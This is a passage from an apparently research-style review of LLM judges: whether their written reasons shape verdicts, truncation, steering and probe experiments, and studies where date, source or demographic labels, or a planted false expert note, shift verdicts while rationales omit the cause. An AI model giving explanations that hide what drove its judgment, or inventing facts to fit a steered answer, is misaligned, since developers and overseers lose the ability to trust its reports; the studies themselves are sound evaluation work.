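Writing the rationales first probably worked less well because of how the training rationales were produced. A larger Llama model wrote them after being told the human scores, so they were post-hoc by design. When RaDME writes its rationale first, it lacks the score that shaped those training examples. An unjustified opening remark about thin content can then pull the score down. Do and colleagues likewise suggest that a rationale varies more when there is no score to anchor it.

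A GPT-4 judge also rated 100 rationales and gave higher ratings to those written after the score. But one of its criteria was how well the rationale justified the assigned score, which a post-hoc rationale can easily do without being faithful.

Tseng, Akgun and Liu (2026) found in *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* that the benefit of reasoning first depended on the criterion and the rubric. GPT-5.1 graded statistics questions, meant for students to attempt before a lesson, on openness (how free students were to construct their own answers) and depth (from recall to analysis). The table shows how often GPT-5.1 gave the same grade as an experienced instructor when it scored immediately and when it wrote a rationale before scoring.

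| Rubric | Openness | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 55.7% → 63.0% | 70.5% → 87.0% |
| Revised | 83.3% → 94.5% | 95.0% → 95.0% |

With the revised rubric, the rationale helped on openness but not on depth. For openness, the judge had to list plausible answers to the question and check that they really differed, which gave it something new to base the score on. For depth, the revised rubric already contained an explicit decision rule, which left little room for improvement. With the vaguer initial rubric, a rationale had raised agreement on depth by 16.5 points.

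Reasoning did much less to correct a misunderstanding of the criterion. Under the initial rubric, GPT-5.1 tended to call a question closed if it seemed to have one standard answer, even when students had to write their own justification. Revising the rubric raised agreement on openness far more than adding a rationale did, although the rubrics were tested on different sets of questions. Tseng and colleagues do not say whether GPT-5.1's thinking mode was off, so some of the "immediate" scores may have followed hidden reasoning.

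The three studies differ most in what the reasons contributed. The reasons Tseng's judge wrote before scoring were useful, whereas RaDME imitated justifications for scores it had not yet chosen. Chen's experiment can show only that the scores changed. None of the results fits the view that a judge always settles its verdict before writing, because if it did, the order or presence of reasons would make no difference.

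These experiments are indirect. A judge reads the request for reasons before it writes anything, so the request could change its initial leaning. RaDME also used a separately trained model for each of its two orders.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A truncation test avoids this problem by keeping the original prompt. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning partway, made the model answer at once and checked whether the answer had changed. If the answer stays the same after an early cut, the model did not need the rest of the reasoning to reach it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites the study as evidence that larger models sometimes ignore their own reasoning when they answer.

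To run the test on a judge with the four-step prompt, an experimenter would save its full output and make shortened copies that stop after each step. One copy would contain no steps at all. The experimenter would then add "VERDICT:" to each copy and let the judge write the next word. Two judges that both correctly fail the car answer might give these invented results:

| Steps kept | Judge A | Judge B |
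|---|---|---|
| None | PASS | FAIL |
| Step 1 | FAIL | FAIL |
| Steps 1 and 2 | FAIL | FAIL |
| Steps 1 to 3 | FAIL | FAIL |

Judge A needed step 1, where it calculated 48 km/h. Judge B would have marked the answer as failing even without writing any steps. Over many answers, the experimenter would report how often each shortened copy led to the original verdict.

That share needs a baseline. If a judge passes 90% of answers, two unrelated verdicts will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The cuts also have to come before any sentence that reveals the verdict. In the MT-Bench example about the price of books, GPT-4 called the wrong total correct in its first sentence, so a cut after that sentence would not show whether the arithmetic that followed affected the verdict. With a judge in thinking mode, the experimenter must cut the thinking text as well as the visible steps, or the judge can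 still rely on its earlier reasoning.

Even if the verdict stays the same after every cut to the steps, the judge may not have settled on it before writing them. Judge B might use its steps when it has them and find the mistake by a shortcut when it doesn't, much as a person can do the same sum on paper or in their head. The test shows only whether the judge needed the steps, not whether it used them.

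None of the three experiments on reasons and scores included a truncation test. The closest evidence on judges comes from Jayarao and colleagues, who compared Qwen3 4B with and without thinking, which resembles cutting all of the reasoning. Turning thinking off changed whether the verdict was right on 4.5% of ordinary chat pairs and 26.5% of hard ones, though some of these changes were due to chance. Most verdicts did not depend on the thinking, but a substantial minority of those on hard pairs probably did.

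A finer version of the test lets the model continue reasoning from each cut instead of forcing an answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, sampling 50 continuations from each step and counting how many reached the original final answer. In one solution, the model twice proposed rechecking its work, in similar words. One of these steps made no difference, but the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

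Other models that read the solutions and tried to pick out the steps that mattered beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best possible result. A person reading a judge's steps may have the same difficulty. The resampling test on the four-step prompt would take 200 continuations for each graded answer, 50 from each of the four starting points.

A judge that reliably calculates 48 km/h will fail the car answer in nearly every continuation, even when resampled from a point before its first step. Its verdict is predictable at that point, but it still depends on a calculation that the judge has not done yet.

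Du and colleagues found that, with thinking on, the share of Qwen3 1.7B's solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to reason. But more reliable reasoning would produce the same figures. Forcing the model to answer before it writes any steps would help to separate the two explanations.

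### Predicting and changing an answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues looked inside five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families for signs that the answer was settled before the steps were written. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible or whether a conclusion follows from a description. No model graded another model's answer, so these were not judging tasks.

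The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:" and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model had written a word. From 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations that came before a final "yes" and subtracted the average of those that came before a final "no":

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers predicted the answer to a new question by measuring how closely the activations pointed in that direction. They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a misleading version. The table gives the range across the five models.

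| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The final answer to questions about anachronisms, such as a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima, was almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning began. Removing the reasoning rarely changed the answer, but misleading reasoning changed most answers. This is one of the mixed cases, in which a model has an early answer but changes it when the written reasoning supports a different one.

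Answers to logical deduction questions were the hardest to predict, and written reasoning generally improved accuracy most on these questions. Yet removing the reasoning changed few of the answers. The models may have worked out some of them only when forced to respond, which is another reason why an unchanged answer does not prove that the model had chosen it before writing the reasoning. The removal test also used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so it probably favoured questions they could answer without much reasoning.

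Activations can predict an answer without affecting it, so the researchers tested for an effect by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote its response, a technique called steering. For every model and task, this changed more answers than adding an equally large vector in a random direction.

Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer. When asked about a sentence involving the footballer Lionel Messi, one wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Others stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. One repeated the question's premise that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. A judge that settles on a verdict early could fail in the same two ways, by inventing a flaw in an answer or by describing the answer accurately and then giving a verdict that ignores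 the description.

Steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly instead of changing an early decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would help show which happened.

The results were also weaker for gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason. Its answers were much harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and steering did no better than a random push. Such models' answers may depend more on what they write, but the failure of one steering method is limited evidence.

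### What judges' activations can tell us

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) examined the activations of models as they judged. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the verdicts of 50 open judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, averaged over both answer orders. A probe trained on the judges' activations predicted the human label correctly 84.6% of the time, without any change to the judges.

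Much of that accuracy may come from superficial features of the answers. On these pairs, always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% they got with randomly shuffled labels. On JudgeBench, where length is little help, a simpler probe scored 54.0% and the verdicts 54.5%.

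It would be easy to conclude that the judges knew the right answer and gave the wrong one. Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid this by separating three claims:

- Information is decodable if a probe can predict the human label from the activations. The probe's results support this claim.
- Activations have a causal effect if changing them changes the verdict. The researchers tested this on 41 judges by copying in activations from a run with the two answers swapped. In the typical judge, this began to reverse the verdict a little over halfway through the model's layers.
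- A judge uses the decoded information if it relies on that information to form its verdict. The researchers do not claim to have shown this.

In the car example, a judge's activations might contain the fact that the two legs take different times, and some change to its activations might turn a pass into a fail. The judge could still have passed the answer only because it was well written.

Another difference is that Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe predicted what people preferred, whereas the probe in Cox's experiment predicted the model's own final answer. The 84.6% result therefore does not show that a judge had settled on a verdict early, and on most of these pairs the judge's verdict differed from the human label.

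These judges also appear not to have written any steps. The method runs the model only once for each answer order and reads the verdict's probabilities directly, so the judge doesn't write out any reasoning first. "Halfway" therefore refers to the calculation of a single token rather than a point in the judge's reasoning. One table in the paper lists a value of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which might suggest that judges usually commit before they reason, but the number is hard to use as evidence without a description of how it was measured.

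*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models that wrote brief reasoning and then a confidence score before giving a verdict on each of 534 JudgeBench pairs. The researchers recorded the models' activations just before the verdict and trained a probe on them to predict whether swapping the order of the two answers would reverse it.

The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.621 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.850 for Qwen3 8B. For every judge, it beat a predictor that combined the stated confidence, the verdict's token probabilities, the answer lengths and the choice. So a judge's activations hold information about its position bias that these other signals lack, even after it has written its reasons. A developer might use such a probe to decide which pairs to judge in both orders. Pairs whose verdicts flip deserve the extra check because the judges' first verdicts were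 right on only 47% to 51% of them, compared with 60% to 69% of the others.

Shaik and colleagues recorded the activations after the reasoning, so they could not tell whether the order of the answers had settled the verdict before the reasoning began. A more direct test would record the activations just before the first step and train a probe on them to predict the judge's own verdict. Accurate predictions on hard pairs would be much stronger evidence of an early verdict than anything in these two studies, but the experimenter would still need to check that the probe was not simply detecting which answer was longer or came first.

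### A verdict that copies the reasoning

Xu concludes from gpt-oss-120b's nearly certain verdict probabilities that the verdict token mostly transcribes a choice the judge has already made in its prose.

But the probabilities can't show whether the judge made that choice while writing or before it started. Changing what the judge has in front of it is more informative. When Xu gave four judges their own lists of evidence for and against each claim, many of their earlier mistakes on conflicting evidence disappeared:

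| Judge | Claims on which it had wrongly chosen a side | No longer chose a side with the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 14 |

Some of these verdicts might have changed on a second run anyway, but the scale of the change suggests that many were not fixed before the judge started writing. But the list did not always help. Mistral Small 4 corrected 14 mistakes and made about 19 new ones, so what it wrote influenced its verdicts without making them more accurate.

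## Verdicts moved by labels that the judge does not mention

Suppose a judge compares two explanations of why the sky is blue, and the prompt dates the first to 2025 and the second to 1950. The judge picks the first and praises its clarity. An experimenter then swaps only the dates and runs the judge again. If it now picks the second explanation and praises its clarity, the dates probably changed the verdict, even though neither rationale mentions them.

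The experimenter controls the dates, so little else could change the verdict. Both explanations keep their positions in the prompt, so position bias affects both runs equally. Over many pairs, the experimenter counts how often the swap changes the verdict and how often the rationale mentions the label.

Earlier studies used a similar design on models that answered questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues steered models towards particular answers. The models justified those answers in their step-by-step reasoning without mentioning what had steered them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put the answer in the prompt as a hint. Models trained to reason often followed the hint but rarely acknowledged it.

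### Two measures for six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied the design to six judges. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of long answers to factual questions on Reddit, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing. After each pair, the prompt gave one sentence about each answer, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)." The researchers invented all the labels, which covered six subjects:

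- the date (2025 or 1950)
- the source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown)
- the author's education (educated or uneducated)
- the author's age (old or young)
- the author's gender (male or female)
- the author's ethnicity (Black or White)

They define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap. The figure they calculate is slightly different:

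shift = share choosing answer 1 under one labelling − share choosing answer 1 under the reverse

*The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah), gives the numbers behind one such result. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950. When the dates were reversed, it chose the first answer 42% of the time, a drop of 30 percentage points.

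At least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, but as many as 86 could have. If 58 verdicts moved towards the newer label and 28 moved away from it, the difference would still be 30. Likewise, the shift can be near zero even when verdicts changed in both directions.

The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that explicitly mention the label, averaged over both labellings. In the 2026 study, any such mention counts, even if the judge does not present the label as a reason for its choice.

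### Dates

The table shows the date-label results for five of the judges. A positive shift means the judge favoured the answer dated 2025.

| Judge | ELI5: shift | ELI5: date mentioned | LitBench: shift | LitBench: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
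| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest date shift on LitBench, at 71 points, and never mentioned the dates.

GPT-4o's rationales on ELI5 give no sign that the dates mattered. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in more than half of its rationales, but its verdicts shifted by about as much as GPT-4o's. Gemma's and Llama's verdicts both shifted by 37 points, although Gemma often mentioned the dates and Llama never did. Mentioning a label evidently doesn't remove its effect, and someone who read only the rationales could not tell how large it was.

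A date may be relevant to a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 could be out of date. A judge could reasonably use the date to decide a close case, but it should then mention this in its rationale. This defence is weaker for LitBench, because a story does not become less coherent with age.

### Source, education and other labels

The next table gives shifts on LitBench for two other kinds of label, with the share of rationales that mention the label in brackets.

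| Judge | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points (0%) | 8 points (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 points (0%) | 19 points (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 points (1.5%) | 35 points (6.5%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 points (0%) | 74 points (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 points (0%) | 65 points (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 points (0%) | 46 points (5.5%) |

The acknowledgment rate is an average over all rationales, including those for verdicts that did not change. This makes little difference for Qwen3-235B and education. At least 74 pairs changed, so at least 148 rationales are for changed verdicts. Only 26 of all 200 rationales mention education, so at least 82% of those for changed verdicts left it out. For the same judge and dates on ELI5, the average is much less informative, because the 114 rationales that mention a date could include all or none of those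 for changed verdicts.

Gender labels produced shifts of between −6 and 4 points, and no judge mentioned them. Ethnicity labels also had little net effect, but Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its ELI5 rationales, even though the shift was only −3 points. Whether a judge mentions a label is therefore poor evidence of whether the label influenced its verdict.

With 100 pairs, shifts this small could be due to chance, and a real effect of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used up to 2,500 cases to look for such effects in seven models that made decisions about job, loan and university applicants. They first set aside factors that a model often cited when it decided the unaltered cases. They then altered the cases to vary each remaining factor and, where the decision changed, measured how often the reasoning cited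 that factor. Merely repeating a detail from the application did not count as citing it.

One test varied a sentence about a loan applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the first but found that other strengths outweighed it in the second. These models assessed people rather than answers, but a judge could reinterpret an answer's merits in the same way.

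### The reason comes after the choice

The judge in both label studies had to return two fields, "selected_response" and then "reason", so it wrote the reason too late to influence the choice. The studies show that explanations written after a verdict can leave out a label that changed it. They don't show whether steps written before the verdict would mention the label or weaken its effect.

*The Silent Judge* tested only date and source labels, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, and found that no rationale mentioned a label. It adds little independent support for the later study, because GPT-4o's date shifts are the same in both (30 and 16 points) and may come from the same runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash can produce hidden reasoning before it answers. The paper doesn't report whether this feature was on and examines only the short rationales, so hidden reasoning may have preceded some of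 its verdicts.

A model can omit a cause from its later explanation even when that cause is written out in its own reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. In the model's thinking text, they inserted an instruction to leave out an item it almost always included, such as Einstein. One version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and another gave a milder reason, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups.

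Without the inserted sentence, the models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. The extreme version cut this to between 8% and 26%, depending on the model. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged the inserted reasoning in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases. With the milder version, the range was 14.2% to 70.9%. These were not judging tasks, but they suggest that anyone auditing a judge should read its thinking text, where available, as well as its closing explanation.

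### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful. An explanation compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it may be incomplete without being false. If a judge rejects the answer of 50 km/h and explains that the car averages 48 km/h, that may be its real reason, even if the answer's brevity also counted slightly against the answer.

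In one study, small models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint: a professor's opinion, hidden-looking metadata containing the answer, or black squares beside an option. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention it. But replacing those texts with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60% in one, so some of the reasoning that omitted the hint still affected the answer.

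Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many reasoning texts for each question. If a model mentions a hint in c of n samples, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. They take the rise as a sign that much of the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful.

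However, the figure can be high even when a model often leaves out the hint. A model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries, but a person who reads one rationale will usually find no mention of it. The program that detected mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The chance of at least one false report grows with the number of samples, so false reports may account for part of the rise.

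Their strongest evidence comes from measuring how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. The same method could test a judge that writes its steps first. In this invented example, an experimenter combines two prompts with two sets of steps, neither of which mentions a date:

| Prompt | Steps inserted before the verdict | Chance of choosing answer A |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | Written without dates | 0.50 |
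| A dated 2025, B dated 1950 | Written without dates | 0.55 |
| No dates | Written with those dates in the prompt | 0.75 |

The direct effect of the dates is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. Their indirect effect, through the steps, is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The dates would have changed the verdict mainly by changing which merits the judge wrote down.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's opinion had an indirect effect in all three small models, even when the reasoning did not mention the professor. For the metadata, the closest of their hints to a date or author label, the direct effect was generally larger. Resampling also did little to bring out mentions of the metadata in the small models.

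This defence does not apply to the rationales in the two label studies. Those judges chose before they explained, so the label could not have affected the choice through the explanation. The argument about incompleteness is still somewhat plausible for close pairs, where the two answers may have been almost equal in merit and the label decided between them. It is less convincing for larger shifts, such as the 71-point shift in Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts, where the labels decided most of the comparisons.

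If a judge writes its steps before its verdict, someone might defend the rationale by showing that the steps helped to produce the verdict, but the rationale would still omit something that shaped those steps. A developer who relied on it to learn whether author labels affect the grades would be misled. The developer can test for that effect directly by swapping the labels and comparing the grades.

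### Judges that reason or investigate first

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told three judges what would happen to the models being graded, for example that high safety scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. One of the judges, DeepSeek-R1-32B, showed its thinking before its verdict. On 150 borderline replies to harmful requests, the deployment sentence reduced the share that this judge called unsafe from 33.1% to 23.3%. On a similar set from another benchmark, the sentence raised the share from 34.9% to 37.2%, so the drop may be partly due to chance.

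A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1-32B's thinking text found no reference to these consequences. That result is hard to trust, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should have appeared by chance a few times in thousands of passages about harmful content. The paper also gives the number of judgments searched as 4,560, but its detailed results for this judge add up to 3,460.

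*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence about recent judges. Its judges, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, assessed whether another model had completed a task, and could run code, inspect files or query a database before deciding. The researchers added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's usual verdict. On some datasets, this overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

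In one task, a model had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements, but wrote that it would defer to the expert, and failed the work. The judge therefore disclosed the cause of its wrong verdict in its rationale. In another task, the judge confirmed that the model had moved all 21 files, then failed the work, saying that some of the new locations were "debatable". Without the note, it had passed the same work.

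A panel of three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes as cases like these, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. Brown and colleagues do not report how often the rationales mentioned the expert, so their results can't be compared with the acknowledgment rates above. Their note also differs from an author label because it asserts a verdict. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect on Sonnet 4.6 as irrelevant text of the same length.

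Judges do mention some of the cues that move their verdicts. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, GPT-5.5 chose an answer with added source labels and citation marks over a version with the same content in 85.8% of comparisons. When GPT-5.5 and two other recent judges made this choice, their rationales almost always mentioned sources or citations, and often described the chosen answer as better supported or easier to verify.

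Judges may mention a cue more readily when they can present it as a merit. Citations look like evidence, and a recent date can suggest that a factual answer is up to date, which could explain why Gemma and Qwen often mention dates on ELI5 but almost never on LitBench. But their mentions of ethnicity don't fit this explanation. An experimenter could test whether written steps help by repeating the label swaps with the two output fields reversed, or with prompts such as those in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which make the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference.

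## Fixing the evidence before stating a preference

The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested chose an answer first and explained it afterwards, usually without mentioning the label that had moved the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested whether labels lose influence when a judge has to write down its evidence before it states a preference. They compared three prompts on pairs of summaries:

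- The direct prompt asks which summary is better and why.
- The guided prompt also names four criteria to judge by: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- Proof-Before-Preference makes the judge record quoted evidence on each criterion, score the summaries from that record, and only then rank them.

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr. None has a thinking mode, and all are far weaker than current judges.

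### Notes, scores, then a ranking

In this constructed example of Proof-Before-Preference, the document reads "On Tuesday the council approved repairs to the bridge. Work should begin in May and cost about $2 million." Summary 1 is "The council approved bridge repairs that will cost $2 million." Summary 2 is "The council approved bridge repairs. Work should begin in May and cost about $2 million."

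In the first turn, the judge writes a note on each summary for each criterion and quotes the words that support the note. It can't give a score or verdict yet. The notes are then final, so the judge can't rewrite them to suit a later preference. In the second turn, the judge uses only the notes to give each summary 0 to 5 points per criterion.

| Criterion | Note on summary 1 | Points | Note on summary 2 | Points |
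|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "will cost $2 million" drops the document's "about" | 4 | "about $2 million" matches the document | 5 |
| Completeness | Omits "begin in May" | 3 | Includes "begin in May" but omits "On Tuesday" | 4 |
| Conciseness | "approved bridge repairs" appears once, with no filler | 5 | "approved bridge repairs" appears once, with no filler | 5 |
| Fluency | "repairs that will cost" reads smoothly | 5 | "Work should begin in May" reads smoothly | 5 |

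In the third turn, the judge adds up the points, here 17 and 19, and ranks summary 2 first. Its one-sentence justification has to cite the notes, such as the note that summary 1 leaves out the start date.

After the first turn, this judge could favour summary 1 only by giving scores that contradict its own notes. The first turn is less protected against bias because the printed prompt shows the labels alongside the summaries. A judge biased towards the label on summary 1 could leave the missing start date out of its notes. A program can check that a quotation exists, as VERDI does, but not that the judge quoted everything relevant.

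### The same texts under different labels

The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied what the judge was told about them:

- No labels.
- True labels, which identify one summary as a language model's and the other as the work of an older program that copies sentences from the document.
- Swapped labels.
- Uninformative labels, which look credible but reveal nothing about quality.
- A late reveal, in which the judge gives a verdict under swapped labels, learns the true ones and judges again.

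For most tests, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them. The pairs were made this way so that any preference that appeared with the labels couldn't come from a real difference in quality. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties and the other 92.

The table shows how verdicts on 1,000 pairs changed when the true labels appeared. Summary 1 is the one labelled as a language model's.

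| Judge | Direct: chose summary 1 | Guided: called a tie | Fixed evidence: called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% → 100% | 84.0% → 21.5% | 93.7% → 92.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% → 86% | 80.4% → 19.8% | 92.4% → 92.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% → 100% | 71.0% → 7.6% | 82.4% → 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% → 75% | 72.8% → 10.3% | 88.5% → 87.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% → 100% | 73.5% → 12.8% | 89.7% → 89.5% |

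Without labels, the judges recognised 71% to 84% of the pairs as equal with the guided prompt, 82% to 94% with Proof-Before-Preference, and none with the direct prompt. They may have recognised none with the direct prompt because they could not declare a tie. The printed prompt offers "Tie" as an option, but the appendix describes the direct judge as unable to choose it.

Labels removed most of the guided prompt's advantage. Gemma called 84% of pairs equal without labels, but preferred the summary with the language-model label in 68% of pairs once labels were added. Uninformative labels also changed the guided judges' verdicts, though not always in the same direction. Qwen2.5 chose summary 2 for 77% of pairs with these labels and 10% without any. When the evidence was fixed, neither kind of label changed the verdicts much.

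### Reversals after the true labels appear

The late reveal produced the largest difference between the prompts. These are the shares of verdicts that changed once the judge learned the true labels:

| Judge | Direct | Guided | Fixed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

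Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and ran each test once. If each rate is based on 1,000 pairs, a rate of 80% has a standard error of only about 1.3 points, so random variation in which pairs were chosen can't explain a gap this large. The cause of the reversals is harder to establish.

With the direct prompt, Mistral chose "summary 1" for all 1,000 pairs, under both the true and the swapped labels. Mistral followed the label both times if "summary 1" means whichever text carries the language-model label, and correcting the labels should then reverse its verdicts. But if "summary 1" is the same text throughout, Mistral chose that text regardless of its label, and the 76% reversal rate must have another cause. The paper supports both readings. Its definitions put the favoured label on summary 2 after the swap, but part of the appendix still describes summary 1 as the side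 the label favours.

Another possible cause is that a correction implies the first verdict was mistaken. An experimenter could test this by asking the judge to reconsider without revealing anything. Dutta and Moharir (2026) ran that control in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judging 100 pairs of chatbot answers. A neutral request to reconsider changed none of 200 verdicts, and an exact repeat of the original prompt changed two. Challenges that favoured the rejected answer reversed 49% of verdicts, and those that cited disagreement from experts reversed 74%.

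So a second look alone did not make these judges' verdicts unstable, though smaller models' verdicts may be less stable. Pressing the judges towards one answer did, but their verdicts did not always move towards that answer. When Dutta and Moharir chose the favoured answer without regard to the first verdict, 19.4% of verdicts changed, but with no more net movement towards that answer than neutral reconsideration produced. Revealing the labels late could likewise change verdicts by casting doubt on the first one, rather than through the labels' content.

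### A judge that always answers "tie"

A judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on all these tests, because it would recognise every equal pair, ignore every label and never reverse its verdict. The two human annotators would also agree with it more than 90% of the time. Proof-Before-Preference comes close to calling every pair a tie, so its stability could reflect either careful use of evidence or an inability to tell summaries apart.

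The scoring method may cause some of the ties, because judges tend to repeat the same score. If a judge gives both summaries a 4 on every criterion, they tie at 16 whatever the notes contain.

Pairs with a clear difference in quality would show which explanation is right. The researchers compared language-model summaries with those from sentence-copying programs, and judges preferred the language model's in at least 97% of cases. But the researchers don't say which prompt produced those results, so it remains unknown whether a judge that fixes its evidence first can still pick the better summary.

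Fixing the evidence also did not always prevent ties from becoming preferences. With swapped labels, Gemma's verdict was a preference on only 77 of 1,000 pairs, yet about 220 of its verdicts changed after the reveal. If both tests used the same pairs, at least 143 of those changes were from a tie to a preference, even though the texts were the same and the notes were supposed to be final.

### Padding and confident wording

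A developer can remove an author label from the prompt but can't remove style, because it is part of the answer. Tapwal and colleagues therefore altered one summary in each pair, either adding fluent but redundant text or making its tone more assertive without changing the facts. The table gives the range across the five judges.

| Change to one summary | Measure | Direct | Guided | Fixed evidence |
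|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Rise in verdicts for the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Padding | Explanations that echo the change | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Confident wording | Rise in verdicts for the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Confident wording | Explanations that echo the change | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

The judge was swayed more with the guided prompt than with the direct one, which counts against the assumption that a list of things to consider makes a judge more careful. The researchers explain that criteria can lead a judge to reward the wrong feature. The judge gives an assertive tone extra credit for fluency or authority, and can then describe certainty as precision and length as detail. If summary 1 in the bridge example also contained the sentence "This is an important decision about the bridge," a judge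 asked about completeness might count it as extra coverage, although it adds no fact. Proof-Before-Preference would require the judge to quote that sentence and find something in the document that it covers.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. It fits the LLMBar result, where judges often favoured the more polished answer in their written reasoning. However, conciseness was one of the four criteria, so the guided prompt also gave judges a reason to mark padding down, but authority was not a criterion. The researchers did not test their explanation by removing one criterion at a time. The ranges for the direct and guided prompts also overlap, so the missing confidence intervals matter more here than for the late reveal.

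Larger judges provide a partial check. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; not the paper of the same title by Thakur and colleagues) tested five of them on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other with no new facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would get 0.

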